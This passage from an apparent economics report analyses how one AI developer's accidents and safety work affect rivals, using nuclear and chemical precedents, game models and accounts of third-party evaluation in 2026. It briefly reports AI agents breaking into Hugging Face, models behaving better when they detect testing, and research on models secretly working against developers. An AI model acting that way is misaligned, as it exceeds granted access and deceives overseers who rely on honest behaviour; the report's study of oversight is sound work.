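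Participants then rated how likely assistants of that kind were to do various immoral things, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating for chatbot assistants was 2.74 after the ordinary story and 3.93 after the story of sabotage, an increase of 1.19. For human assistants, it rose from 2.67 to 3.49, an increase of 0.82. In both cases, one assistant's bad behaviour made participants think worse of the whole group. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

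The second experiment, with 684 participants, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about AIs or humans in general. One bad AI still made people think worse of AIs in general, but one bad human no longer made them think worse of humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are. They also describe 13 earlier experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with more than 3,000 participants, on errors in government welfare programmes. In those experiments, an AI's failure affected judgments of other AIs more than a human's failure affected judgments of other humans.

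These results support the assumption that people judge AIs as a group, but they can't be used to estimate lost sales. The stories were hypothetical, and participants answered immediately after reading them. Participants rated chatbots or AIs in general, so the experiments cannot separate damage to the maker's other products from damage to its rivals. A customer choosing between two named companies may distinguish between them more sharply. The assistant in the story also acted on purpose, and people may react differently to a mistake.

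### What Three Mile Island did to other nuclear operators

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) uses "AI Three Mile Island" to mean an accident that would damage the reputation of the whole AI industry. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, counts preventing such an accident as one of the industry's collective action problems.

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania malfunctioned. According to *Panic at Three Mile Island*, on the engineering history site ETHW, over 100,000 people fled the area, although the radiation released had a negligible effect on health. The owner, General Public Utilities, cut its dividend and warned shareholders that it might go bankrupt. Four years later, the estimated cost of the clean-up was $975 million.

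Companies that had no part in the Three Mile Island accident paid for its regulatory consequences. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes the stricter inspections, new training standards and licensing changes that followed. According to ETHW, the increased oversight caused huge rises in operating costs, which led many utilities to cancel or abandon planned plants. But the accident does not explain all of the cancellations. *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (Chen, Linke and Zumwalt, 1983) quotes a contemporary report that nuclear costs were "already vastly higher than imagined" when the accident happened.

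Other operators also learned from the accident, partly through a new industry body. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* cites more than 40 years of steady improvement in plant performance as proof. But the institute is a trade association with an interest in the claim, and we can't tell from the improvement alone how much came from this accident, from regulation or from ordinary experience.

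Share prices give a quicker measure of what investors thought the accident would cost other companies. An event study estimates how a company's shares usually move with the market and attributes any further movement after an event to that event. *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Accidents* (Aktar, 2005) reports an event study by Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983). Five weeks after Three Mile Island, shares in 83 electric utilities had fallen by 4% on average. Utilities with at least 20% nuclear capacity had lost 6.6%, and those running reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox, which also made Three Mile Island's, had lost 6.9%.

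Lenders also reacted. *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia* (Barrett, Heuson and Kolb, 1986) found that the extra interest investors demanded for holding utility bonds rose across the industry, even for companies without nuclear plants. Aktar reports that the rise was much larger for companies with nuclear plants.

Chen and colleagues found no comparable loss in share prices. They followed 17 utilities that operated nuclear plants and 28 that had none, from 60 weeks before the accident to 60 weeks after it. Apart from General Public Utilities, the companies' cumulative market-adjusted returns fluctuated around zero. *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* also warns that the method used by Bowen and colleagues may mislead.

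Both findings can be right. After the accident, the nuclear group's weekly returns typically varied by about 2%. Random movements of that size add up to roughly 15% over 60 weeks, enough to hide an early fall of 4 to 7%. Chen and colleagues' more elaborate test, which allowed for changes in risk, found no statistically significant loss even for General Public Utilities, whose weekly abnormal returns had added up to about −87%. Since the test missed a loss that large, it is weak evidence against smaller losses elsewhere.

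Chen and colleagues did find that returns became much more volatile. The standard deviation of weekly returns rose from 1.1% to 2.1% for the nuclear group. But it rose almost as much for utilities without nuclear plants, from 1.0% to 1.9%, while the overall market changed little. Investors may have become more nervous about all utilities, or something else, such as the sharp rise in interest rates later that year, may have affected the sector.

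### A reactor accident abroad

Aktar's study of the April 1986 Chernobyl disaster separates investors' worries about regulation from their worries about similar equipment. The Soviet reactors differed in basic design from almost all American ones, yet shares in 99 US utilities fell by an average of 2.1% relative to the market in three days.

| Type of US utility | Companies | Change relative to the market |
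|---|---|---|
| More than 40% nuclear | 6 | −2.6% |
| 20 to 40% nuclear | 13 | −1.9% |
| Less than 20% nuclear | 11 | −1.6% |
| No nuclear plants or plans | 37 | −0.2% |
| Building nuclear plants | 27 | −4.5% |
| Existing or past trouble with regulators | 17 | −5.6% |

A company can be building a plant and also have trouble with its regulator, so Aktar estimated the effects together to separate them. Each additional 10 percentage points of nuclear capacity was associated with a loss of about 0.4%, building a plant with a further loss of about 2%, and trouble with regulators with a further loss of about 2.4%. The number of people living near a company's reactors made no statistically significant difference.

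Investors therefore seem to have expected stricter regulation that would cost most where plants still needed approval. If they had mainly feared a similar accident in the United States, operators near large populations would probably have lost more. Utilities with no nuclear plants lost 0.2%, which was not statistically significant, so investors did not mark down the whole electricity industry. An earlier study by Kalra, Henderson and Raines found the largest losses among utilities with less than 20% nuclear capacity. Aktar attributed this odd result to how they sorted the companies.

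By analogy, an AI accident would cost the most to developers that regulators associate with it and that still need permission for something, such as a data centre or a new model. But the comparison is imperfect, because utilities' profits already depended on public regulators before either accident.

### Bhopal and two oil spills

In December 1984, a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed about 4,000 people and injured about 200,000. *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994) found that the shares of other chemical companies fell significantly. Companies that had disclosed more environmental information in their financial reports before the disaster lost less.

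This would be expected if outsiders rely on the group's record mainly when they know little about the company itself. In the hospital example, better information about developers' pasts would let a careful developer keep its wide access. But the companies that disclosed more may also have been cleaner or better prepared for new rules. Then publishing more would not by itself have protected the others.

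Oil spills show that an accident can help or hurt rivals overall. *The BP Oil Spill* reports that BP's accident reduced the share prices of oil and gas companies operating in US waters. It contrasts this with Patten and Nance (1998), who found that other oil and gas companies gained after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill. Event studies measure only the combined effect of all channels, so rivals can gain even when an accident reduces trust or leads to stricter regulation. After the Exxon Valdez spill, investors may have expected rivals to gain more from higher prices or new business than they would lose from stricter rules.

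### When care pays less because others are careless

A company that expects its rivals to have accidents may also take less care. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, worked out when this happens, using airline baggage as their main example. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a dangerous bag may still arrive from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 began its journey in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag containing it when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London.

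In a simple model with two AI developers, each has a 20% chance of causing an accident unless it takes a precaution, and half of these accidents spread to the other developer. A developer loses 100 if it suffers an accident, whether its own or the other developer's, and can suffer this loss only once. The precaution costs 19 and prevents a developer's own accidents, but does not protect it against those that spread from the other developer.

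If both developers are careless, each has a 20% chance of an accident at home. In the remaining 80% of cases, there is a 10% chance that the other's accident reaches it, which adds 8 percentage points to its risk. The expected loss is therefore 28.

| The other developer | Expected cost with the precaution | Expected cost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 19 | 20 |
| Careless | 19 + 10 = 29 | 20 + 8 = 28 |

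Each developer saves 1 by matching its rival, whether the rival is careful or careless. Two outcomes are therefore stable: both careful, at a cost of 19 each, and both careless, at an expected cost of 28 each.

The precaution is worth up to 20 to a developer when the other developer is careful and up to 18 when it isn't. It is worth less in the second case because 10% of the time the other's accident would lose the developer its 100 anyway, so preventing its own accident would save nothing. If the precaution costs less than 18, each developer does best to take it whatever the other does. If it costs between 18 and 20, each does best to take it only if it expects the other to, so both taking it and neither taking it are stable outcomes.

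If care costs between 20 and 28, the developers are in the same situation as in the earlier example of the shared precaution, and a promise isn't enough to sustain care. If care costs 19, a promise could be enough, because a developer that believes its rival's promise has no reason to break its own.

Developers may also have different costs. If the precaution costs one developer 21 and the other 17, only the second takes it. In a larger group, a few members that invest can make the precaution worthwhile for others, and so on until everyone invests. Kunreuther and Heal compare this tipping effect to how a community settles on one of several competing products.

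How much a larger group weakens each company's incentive to take precautions depends on how accidents spread. In the airline model, a dangerous bag can go to only one other airline, so adding airlines divides the same risk among more possible victims. With the numbers above and three careless companies, the precaution is worth 18.05 to each, almost the same as with two. But Kunreuther and Heal point out that in a computer network, trouble at one machine can reach all the others. If each careless developer separately had a 10% chance of harming each of its rivals, the precaution would be worth 16.2 in a careless group of three, 11.8 in a group of six, and almost nothing in a large enough group.

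The argument depends on the assumption that a developer can lose the 100 only once. If losses added up, two careless developers would expect to lose 30 each, and the precaution would always be worth 20. Repair bills do add up, so a careless rival gives a developer no reason to skip precautions against them. A ban on a type of product, a bankruptcy or a collapse of public trust is closer to a one-time loss. If customers already distrust every AI company, another accident does less damage, so preventing it is worth less.

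### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision.) The breach directly harmed a company that had no part in the decision to run the agents. The company whose systems are affected usually has to start investigating and repairing a breach itself, and any part of the cost that OpenAI does not reimburse is an externality. Because many developers use Hugging Face, a serious enough breach could also disrupt their work.

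Anthropic, Meta and Google had incidents in tests of their models too. Two of these happened in tests run by the same contractor, Irregular, so the risk from shared suppliers is not just theoretical. A developer can demand care from its contractor and refuse to pay for bad work, but it has no such contract with the contractor's other clients, whose experience could have warned it of a problem. The two incidents may still have had different causes, since the contractor's set-up, a developer's instructions and the model's behaviour can all contribute.

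The US Federal Trade Commission is conducting an industry-wide inquiry. Each company under investigation has to pay lawyers and divert staff to answer questions, whether or not its own models caused an incident. If one company's accident had led to the inquiry, that accident would clearly have imposed costs on its rivals. But attributing these expenses to the Hugging Face breach requires evidence that the Commission would not otherwise have investigated the industry. The public may also benefit from the Commission's findings, so the companies' expenses do not measure the loss to society.

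Anthropic's halt of external cyber evaluations, in which outsiders test how well its models can attack or defend computer systems, is harder to assign to a channel. Such a halt deprives the developer of an independent check and the evaluators of work. Anthropic had had trouble in its own tests, so the halt was at least partly a response to its own risks. It would count as an externality of the incidents at other companies only to the extent that Anthropic would not have made it without them.

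## Who pays for testing

When one company's AI model causes an accident, other developers need to find out whether their own models could do the same. They use evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. One evaluation might test whether a model can break into a computer network, and another whether it lies about having finished a task. Developers run many evaluations themselves, and they also work with third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test their models or check their safety practices.

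A good evaluation is expensive to create and much cheaper to repeat on another model, so developers could save a lot by sharing evaluations. But somebody has to pay to create them, and a developer that hires its own examiner has some power over what the examiner reports.

### Five developers and one test suite

To build a suite of tests, experts decide which abilities would be dangerous, write tasks that require them, and try out the tasks to check that they measure those abilities. This work costs the same whether the suite is used on one model or fifty. Each additional model adds only the cost of computing power and of staff to set up the tests and interpret the results.

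Suppose a test suite costs 10 million to build and 1 million to run on each model. Five developers that each build their own suite pay 5 × (10 + 1) = 55 million in total. If they share one, they pay 10 + 5 × 1 = 15 million, or 3 million each instead of 11 million. Sharing saves (n − 1) × F when there are n developers and a suite costs F to build, which comes to 40 million here.

It is hard to set a price that covers the cost of a test suite. Suppose five developers could use a suite that costs $10 million to build and $1 million per test to run. A builder that charges $1 million per test never recovers the $10 million. A price of $3 million covers everything if all five buy, but if one drops out, the other four have to pay $3.5 million each. The one that dropped out may still learn from the published results. Each developer would therefore prefer that another build the suite first, which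 is a free-riding problem.

Developers also have their own reasons to duplicate testing work. They test a model many times during training, when they do not want outsiders to see it, and they use the results to decide what to improve next. A good private test suite is therefore a competitive advantage.

Some duplication is useful to everyone. Suppose all five models have the same dangerous flaw, which would cost 100 million if nobody noticed it, and one suite has an 80% chance of revealing it. The expected loss is 20 million. A second, independently designed suite costs another 15 million and lowers the expected loss to 4 million, a saving of 16 million. A third saves only another 3.2 million, so building more than two is not worth the cost. If the designers of both suites overlook the same things, even the second may not be worth its cost.

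### What tests and evaluators cost

Running existing tests can be cheap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for about $40,000, or less than $2 per run. Writing new questions costs more. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety offered question writers $500,000 in prizes, which does not include the cost of the organisers' own staff.

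Testing for dangerous abilities can require expensive materials. To test whether a model can exploit serious software flaws that the software's maker does not know about, an evaluator may have to buy such flaws. An evaluator explains in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that each one costs $50,000 to $100,000, partly because the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. Buying 20 for a test would cost $1 million to $2 million. One frontier developer replied that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save the evaluator money, but it could put the software's owners at risk without their consent.

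The organisations that do this work are small but growing quickly. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews developers' risk assessments. Beth Barnes founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2022 because she wanted a neutral organisation to develop such tests. It became independent in December 2023, and TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* later put its staff at 20. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. According to CNBC (2026), it received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024 and still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. The two sums are not directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years.

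Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests for particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest much more, at least $1 billion over five years, for a combined average of at least $400 million a year (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). They describe this as building capacity, so it isn't simply the price of testing Anthropic's models.

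Governments also fund evaluators. In 2023, the British government committed £100 million to the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both amounts were start-up funding, and current spending may be very different.

### How a test wears out

A test isn't a pure public good, because sharing it can spoil it for everyone. If its questions reach the internet and a developer trains a model on them, the model may answer correctly without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Each additional user makes a leak more likely.

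Tests also stop distinguishing well between strong models once those models score near the maximum. This has happened to MMLU, a popular benchmark with about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and medicine. TIME reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88% on it in 2024 and that its successor o1 scored 92.3%. Some questions in such large sets have wrong answers marked as correct, so even a perfect model might not reach 100%.

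A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where models believe nobody is watching. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes his statement along with similar worries from outside evaluators.

Wear reduces the saving from sharing a test suite but does not easily remove it. Suppose that a suite costs 10 million to build and 1 million to run on each model, that each of the five developers tests one model a year, and that a private suite lasts two years. Over two years, separate suites cost 5 × (10 + 2) = 60 million. If a shared suite leaks after one year and the developers have to replace it, they pay 2 × 10 + 10 = 30 million in total. Sharing would cost as much as working separately only if they had to build five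 shared suites in two years.

An evaluator can keep its tests useful for longer by keeping the questions secret and running the tests itself. But developers then have to trust it with unreleased models, and other researchers cannot check the quality of the questions. Small organisations may also struggle to keep the questions and models secure. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

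A test's result is closer to a public good than the test itself. Once somebody publishes that a model can find a certain kind of software flaw, every developer knows to check its own models for the same ability. But the developer whose model failed the test may lose customers, so it has less reason than the others to want a thorough test or a public report.

### When the company under test hires the tester

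A developer is the most obvious party to pay for testing its own model, because it creates the risk, needs the results, and can start without waiting for a new law or institution. But an evaluator that depends on the fee has a reason to be lenient. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares this conflict of interest with that of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from consulting for Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. The paper also warns that an evaluator's staff may own shares in the developer or hope to work there later.

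The best evidence on this problem comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked for two years with the state's environmental regulator. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 such plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old rules.

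In the reformed system, the plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and a central pool paid a fixed fee. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did, so about half of all plants broke the limit but were reported as compliant. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors chose numbers to satisfy the regulator.

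The reform made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the largest reductions came from the plants that had polluted most.

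The trial is strong evidence that auditors' honesty depends on who chooses and pays them. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the trial cannot show how well any one of them would work alone. The plants also faced a regulator that could punish them, and honest reports might not have reduced pollution without that threat.

A second evaluator can repeat a test on a saved copy of an AI model, just as a second engineer can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but most dangerous abilities have no agreed limit comparable to the legal limit on smoke. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to know whether results hold outside a test's specific settings. Repeat checks could catch an evaluator that misreported a score, but they would be less useful against one that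 chose an easy test. Randomly assigning evaluators would also be difficult because there are so few of them and their skills differ.

### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would separate evaluators from the companies they test. Frontier developers would contribute, for example, 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, they put the capital spending of top companies at $19 billion to $100 billion each, so each company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. They consider this comparable to the audit fees of large American companies. Philanthropists could also contribute.

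The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, decide who qualifies, and approve the methods. An independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could help set it up. Evaluators who worked with a single company would rotate after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

A developer could not easily punish an evaluator under this system, because cutting its contribution would hurt the whole fund. With five contributors of equal size, a fund of 15 million could also pay for the single shared suite in the earlier example. But a company that stayed out would still benefit from better tests and greater trust in the industry, so the fund has its own free-riding problem unless contributions are compulsory. If a few companies provided most of the money, they could also threaten to leave together.

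Capital spending is an awkward basis for the contributions because two developers that train equally dangerous models could pay very different amounts. A developer that owns its data centres has high capital spending, while one that rents computing power from a cloud company may have little. Basing contributions on spending on computing power, whether bought or rented, would treat developers more equally, but the fund would need access to their accounts to verify the amounts.

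### Charities and governments

Evaluators funded by donations can test models without taking money from the developers. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies give it access to models and free tokens, the units of text that users normally pay for. METR has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Donations are also hard to predict, and Koivula and Tlaie argue that they cannot support enough evaluators. When a charity tests a commercial model for free, its donors pay for work that the developer would otherwise have had to fund or leave undone.

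A developer can also influence a nonprofit evaluator by controlling access to the model. SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology, narrowed its pre-release evaluation of GPT-6 Astra to fit the five business days it had agreed on with OpenAI, but received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power" because evaluators need their permission.

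A government can pay for testing from taxes and, if the law allows, demand access to models. Taxpayers receive much of the benefit, since a dangerous model can harm people who never use it. But a government may favour developers it regards as a national asset, and it may cut a testing institute's budget when its priorities change. Countries can also free-ride on one another. If one country tests a model thoroughly and publishes the results, others have less reason to fund their own institutes.

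However a test is funded, it is worth its cost only if somebody acts on the result. *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations make sense only where regulations require companies to respond to them, and that work on evaluations has drawn effort away from passing such regulations. States have since begun to legislate, and CNBC reports that California's governor signed two bills on independent evaluators in September 2026. Evaluations can also be useful without a law if they lead a developer to delay a release or add safeguards. But if a developer would release its model whatever the result, an 11 million suite protects people only if customers or officials respond to the result.

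### Swapped tests and shared tests

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in what OpenAI described as the first major safety evaluation between AI labs. News Ghana reports that each company gave the other access to versions of its models with some safeguards reduced. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated harmful requests, including some about biological weapons and terrorist attacks. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models had problems with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and with following instructions.

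The companies exchanged access instead of setting a price. Each already had a test suite, so neither had to pay to build one, and each had the skill and a commercial reason to find the other's flaws. Jiahao Sun, who runs another AI company, said the exercise revealed blind spots that internal testing had missed. The findings alone don't prove this, because a company may have known about a flaw before its rival reported it.

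Such exchanges become harder to manage as more companies join. If five developers each evaluated all the others, they would have to run 20 evaluations. A developer may also hesitate to publish a damaging result about a company that is about to publish a result about that developer's models. Smaller developers might have nothing to offer in return for an evaluation.

Governments can share tests too. In November 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes published their first joint pre-release evaluation, which covered an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of cyber tasks for non-experts and 36% of tasks at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Attempts to get around its safeguards also produced answers that the safeguards should have prevented. The institutes tested three other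 models for comparison, and such additional testing is relatively cheap once a test suite exists.

Scale AI, which sells data and testing services, later agreed to develop evaluations with the US institute. A developer could have a model tested once through Scale AI and choose to share the results with a network of institutes in ten countries. At the costs in the earlier example, ten governments that each built a suite for the same five models would pay a total of 10 × (10 + 5) = 150 million, while one shared suite would cost 15 million. Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build costly testing facilities, though it also stood to gain business. Developers could still refuse to take part or share their results.

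### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and other incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. They can watch a model during training, follow the company's decisions and talk to its staff, so they may find problems that a short test before release would miss.

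Unlike a test suite, which developers can share, embedded evaluation requires a separate team at each developer. If general methods cost 1 million to develop and each team costs 10 million, five developers pay 55 million in total when each develops its own methods and 51 million when they share them. A common fund for embedded evaluators would therefore save little money, and its main advantage would be the evaluators' independence.

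Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, whose specialist AI business Faculty leads the work. Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's contribution directly because the work was urgent, but that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies. This resembles the conflict of interest at Arthur Andersen, although there is no evidence that it has affected an evaluation. NPR noted that the companies' press releases did not address it.

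In mid-October, Anthropic announced that it had also given a METR team employee-like access. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public but may not reveal the redacted content.

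These terms are stronger than those the companies first sought. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators still have less freedom. The company plans three tiers of access, and SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic still chooses the evaluators, an arrangement that the Gujarat reform ended.

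NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* describes an earlier project in which METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees from mid-August to late October. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates.

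Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that leaving out details made the work harder for others to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Publishing them could have given rivals valuable knowledge for free and made the race more dangerous. Anthropic had reason to remove the same passages both to protect its profits and to avoid a faster race, so outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

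### The dispute at OpenAI

OpenAI published its own principles for outside evaluators in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles give the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay can keep criminals from using a flaw, but it also gives the company some control over when bad news appears. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators said Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had paused training of its most advanced models.

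Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes posts in which he said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

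Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers' open letter, as reported in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

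OpenAI gave a different account in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It also said it had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described, but did not say what the breach was. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was still finalising contracts with outside evaluators.

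Neither side has published enough evidence for outsiders to decide between them. A company has to be able to punish leaks, or letting outside evaluators in would be reckless. But if employees don't know which conversations with evaluators could get them fired, they will tell evaluators less, even if these dismissals were justified. Balesni said that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak.

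On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four embedded evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

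Critics said this fell short of the access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem privately would have to go elsewhere.

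OpenAI answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the four evaluators credible choices and welcomed the investigations, but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI's announcement mentioned only its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, and he considered those commitments much weaker than Altman's pledge.

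## Safety research and incident reports that rivals use for free

A test may show that a model hides its mistakes, but finding out how to prevent this takes further research. Once one developer publishes a method, its rivals can use it without paying for the research. Economists call this benefit to other companies a knowledge spillover.

Suppose a research project costs a developer 10 and saves it 8 in accidents and complaints. Two rivals that copy the method save 5 each. The total saving is 18, but the developer would lose 2, so it doesn't start the project.

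Competition can push the other way. If the method makes the developer's model noticeably more reliable, the developer may win customers worth 3 from each of its two rivals. It then gains 8 + 6 = 14, which is more than the cost of 10, so it goes ahead. It would also go ahead if the rivals could not copy the method, but the three developers together would then have spent 10 to save 8. The other 6 is only a transfer from the rivals to the developer, though the customers who switch may be better off.

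### What other companies gain and lose

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated knowledge spillovers from business stealing by measuring how close companies are in technology, based on their patent fields, and how close they are in the markets they sell to. When one company does more research, companies that use similar technology but sell something else should gain, while companies that sell similar products but use different technology should lose customers.

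Closeness runs from 0 for companies that share no patent fields to 1 for companies with identical patent profiles. For example, a company with half its patents in software and half in chips has a closeness of 0.71 to one that patents only software. A company's exposure to spillovers is the accumulated research of all other companies, weighted by closeness.

A boom in one field could raise research and sales at all its companies at once, which would look like a spillover. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax credits, which make research cheaper for some companies than for others. They found that knowledge spillovers outweighed business stealing, and that society's return on research was at least twice the company's own. In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 and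 1,985 US companies instead of 705. By what they call a rough calculation, additional research returned 58% to society and 14% to the company that paid for it.

These averages cover all research at listed companies, and the data don't separate out safety research. Frontier developers build similar models and sell them to the same customers, so both effects are probably strong among them, but we can't tell from these averages which is stronger.

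A company usually loses when rivals copy its discoveries, but an AI developer can gain when they copy its safety methods, because a rival's accident could hurt the developer too. Suppose each rival's use of the method lowers the first developer's losses by 1.5. If the developer publishes the method, the project at the start of this section brings it 8 + 3 = 11, which is more than the cost of 10. This reason to publish is stronger when developers are more afraid of a shared disaster.

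### Safety that customers can see

Some safety improvements also make a product better for its customers. A business whose chatbot invents facts will look for a better one, and public leaderboards compare how often chatbots invent facts. Trout reviews economic models in which companies with very similar products compete so hard on safety that they spend too much on it. In the same models, companies take too little care when products differ more and customers switch less easily.

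A customer cannot, however, see that a model's chance of contributing to a rare disaster has fallen from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, and most of the victims would not be customers. Trout argues that developers therefore neglect such risks, citing press reports that they rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after release. OpenAI also disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman systems.

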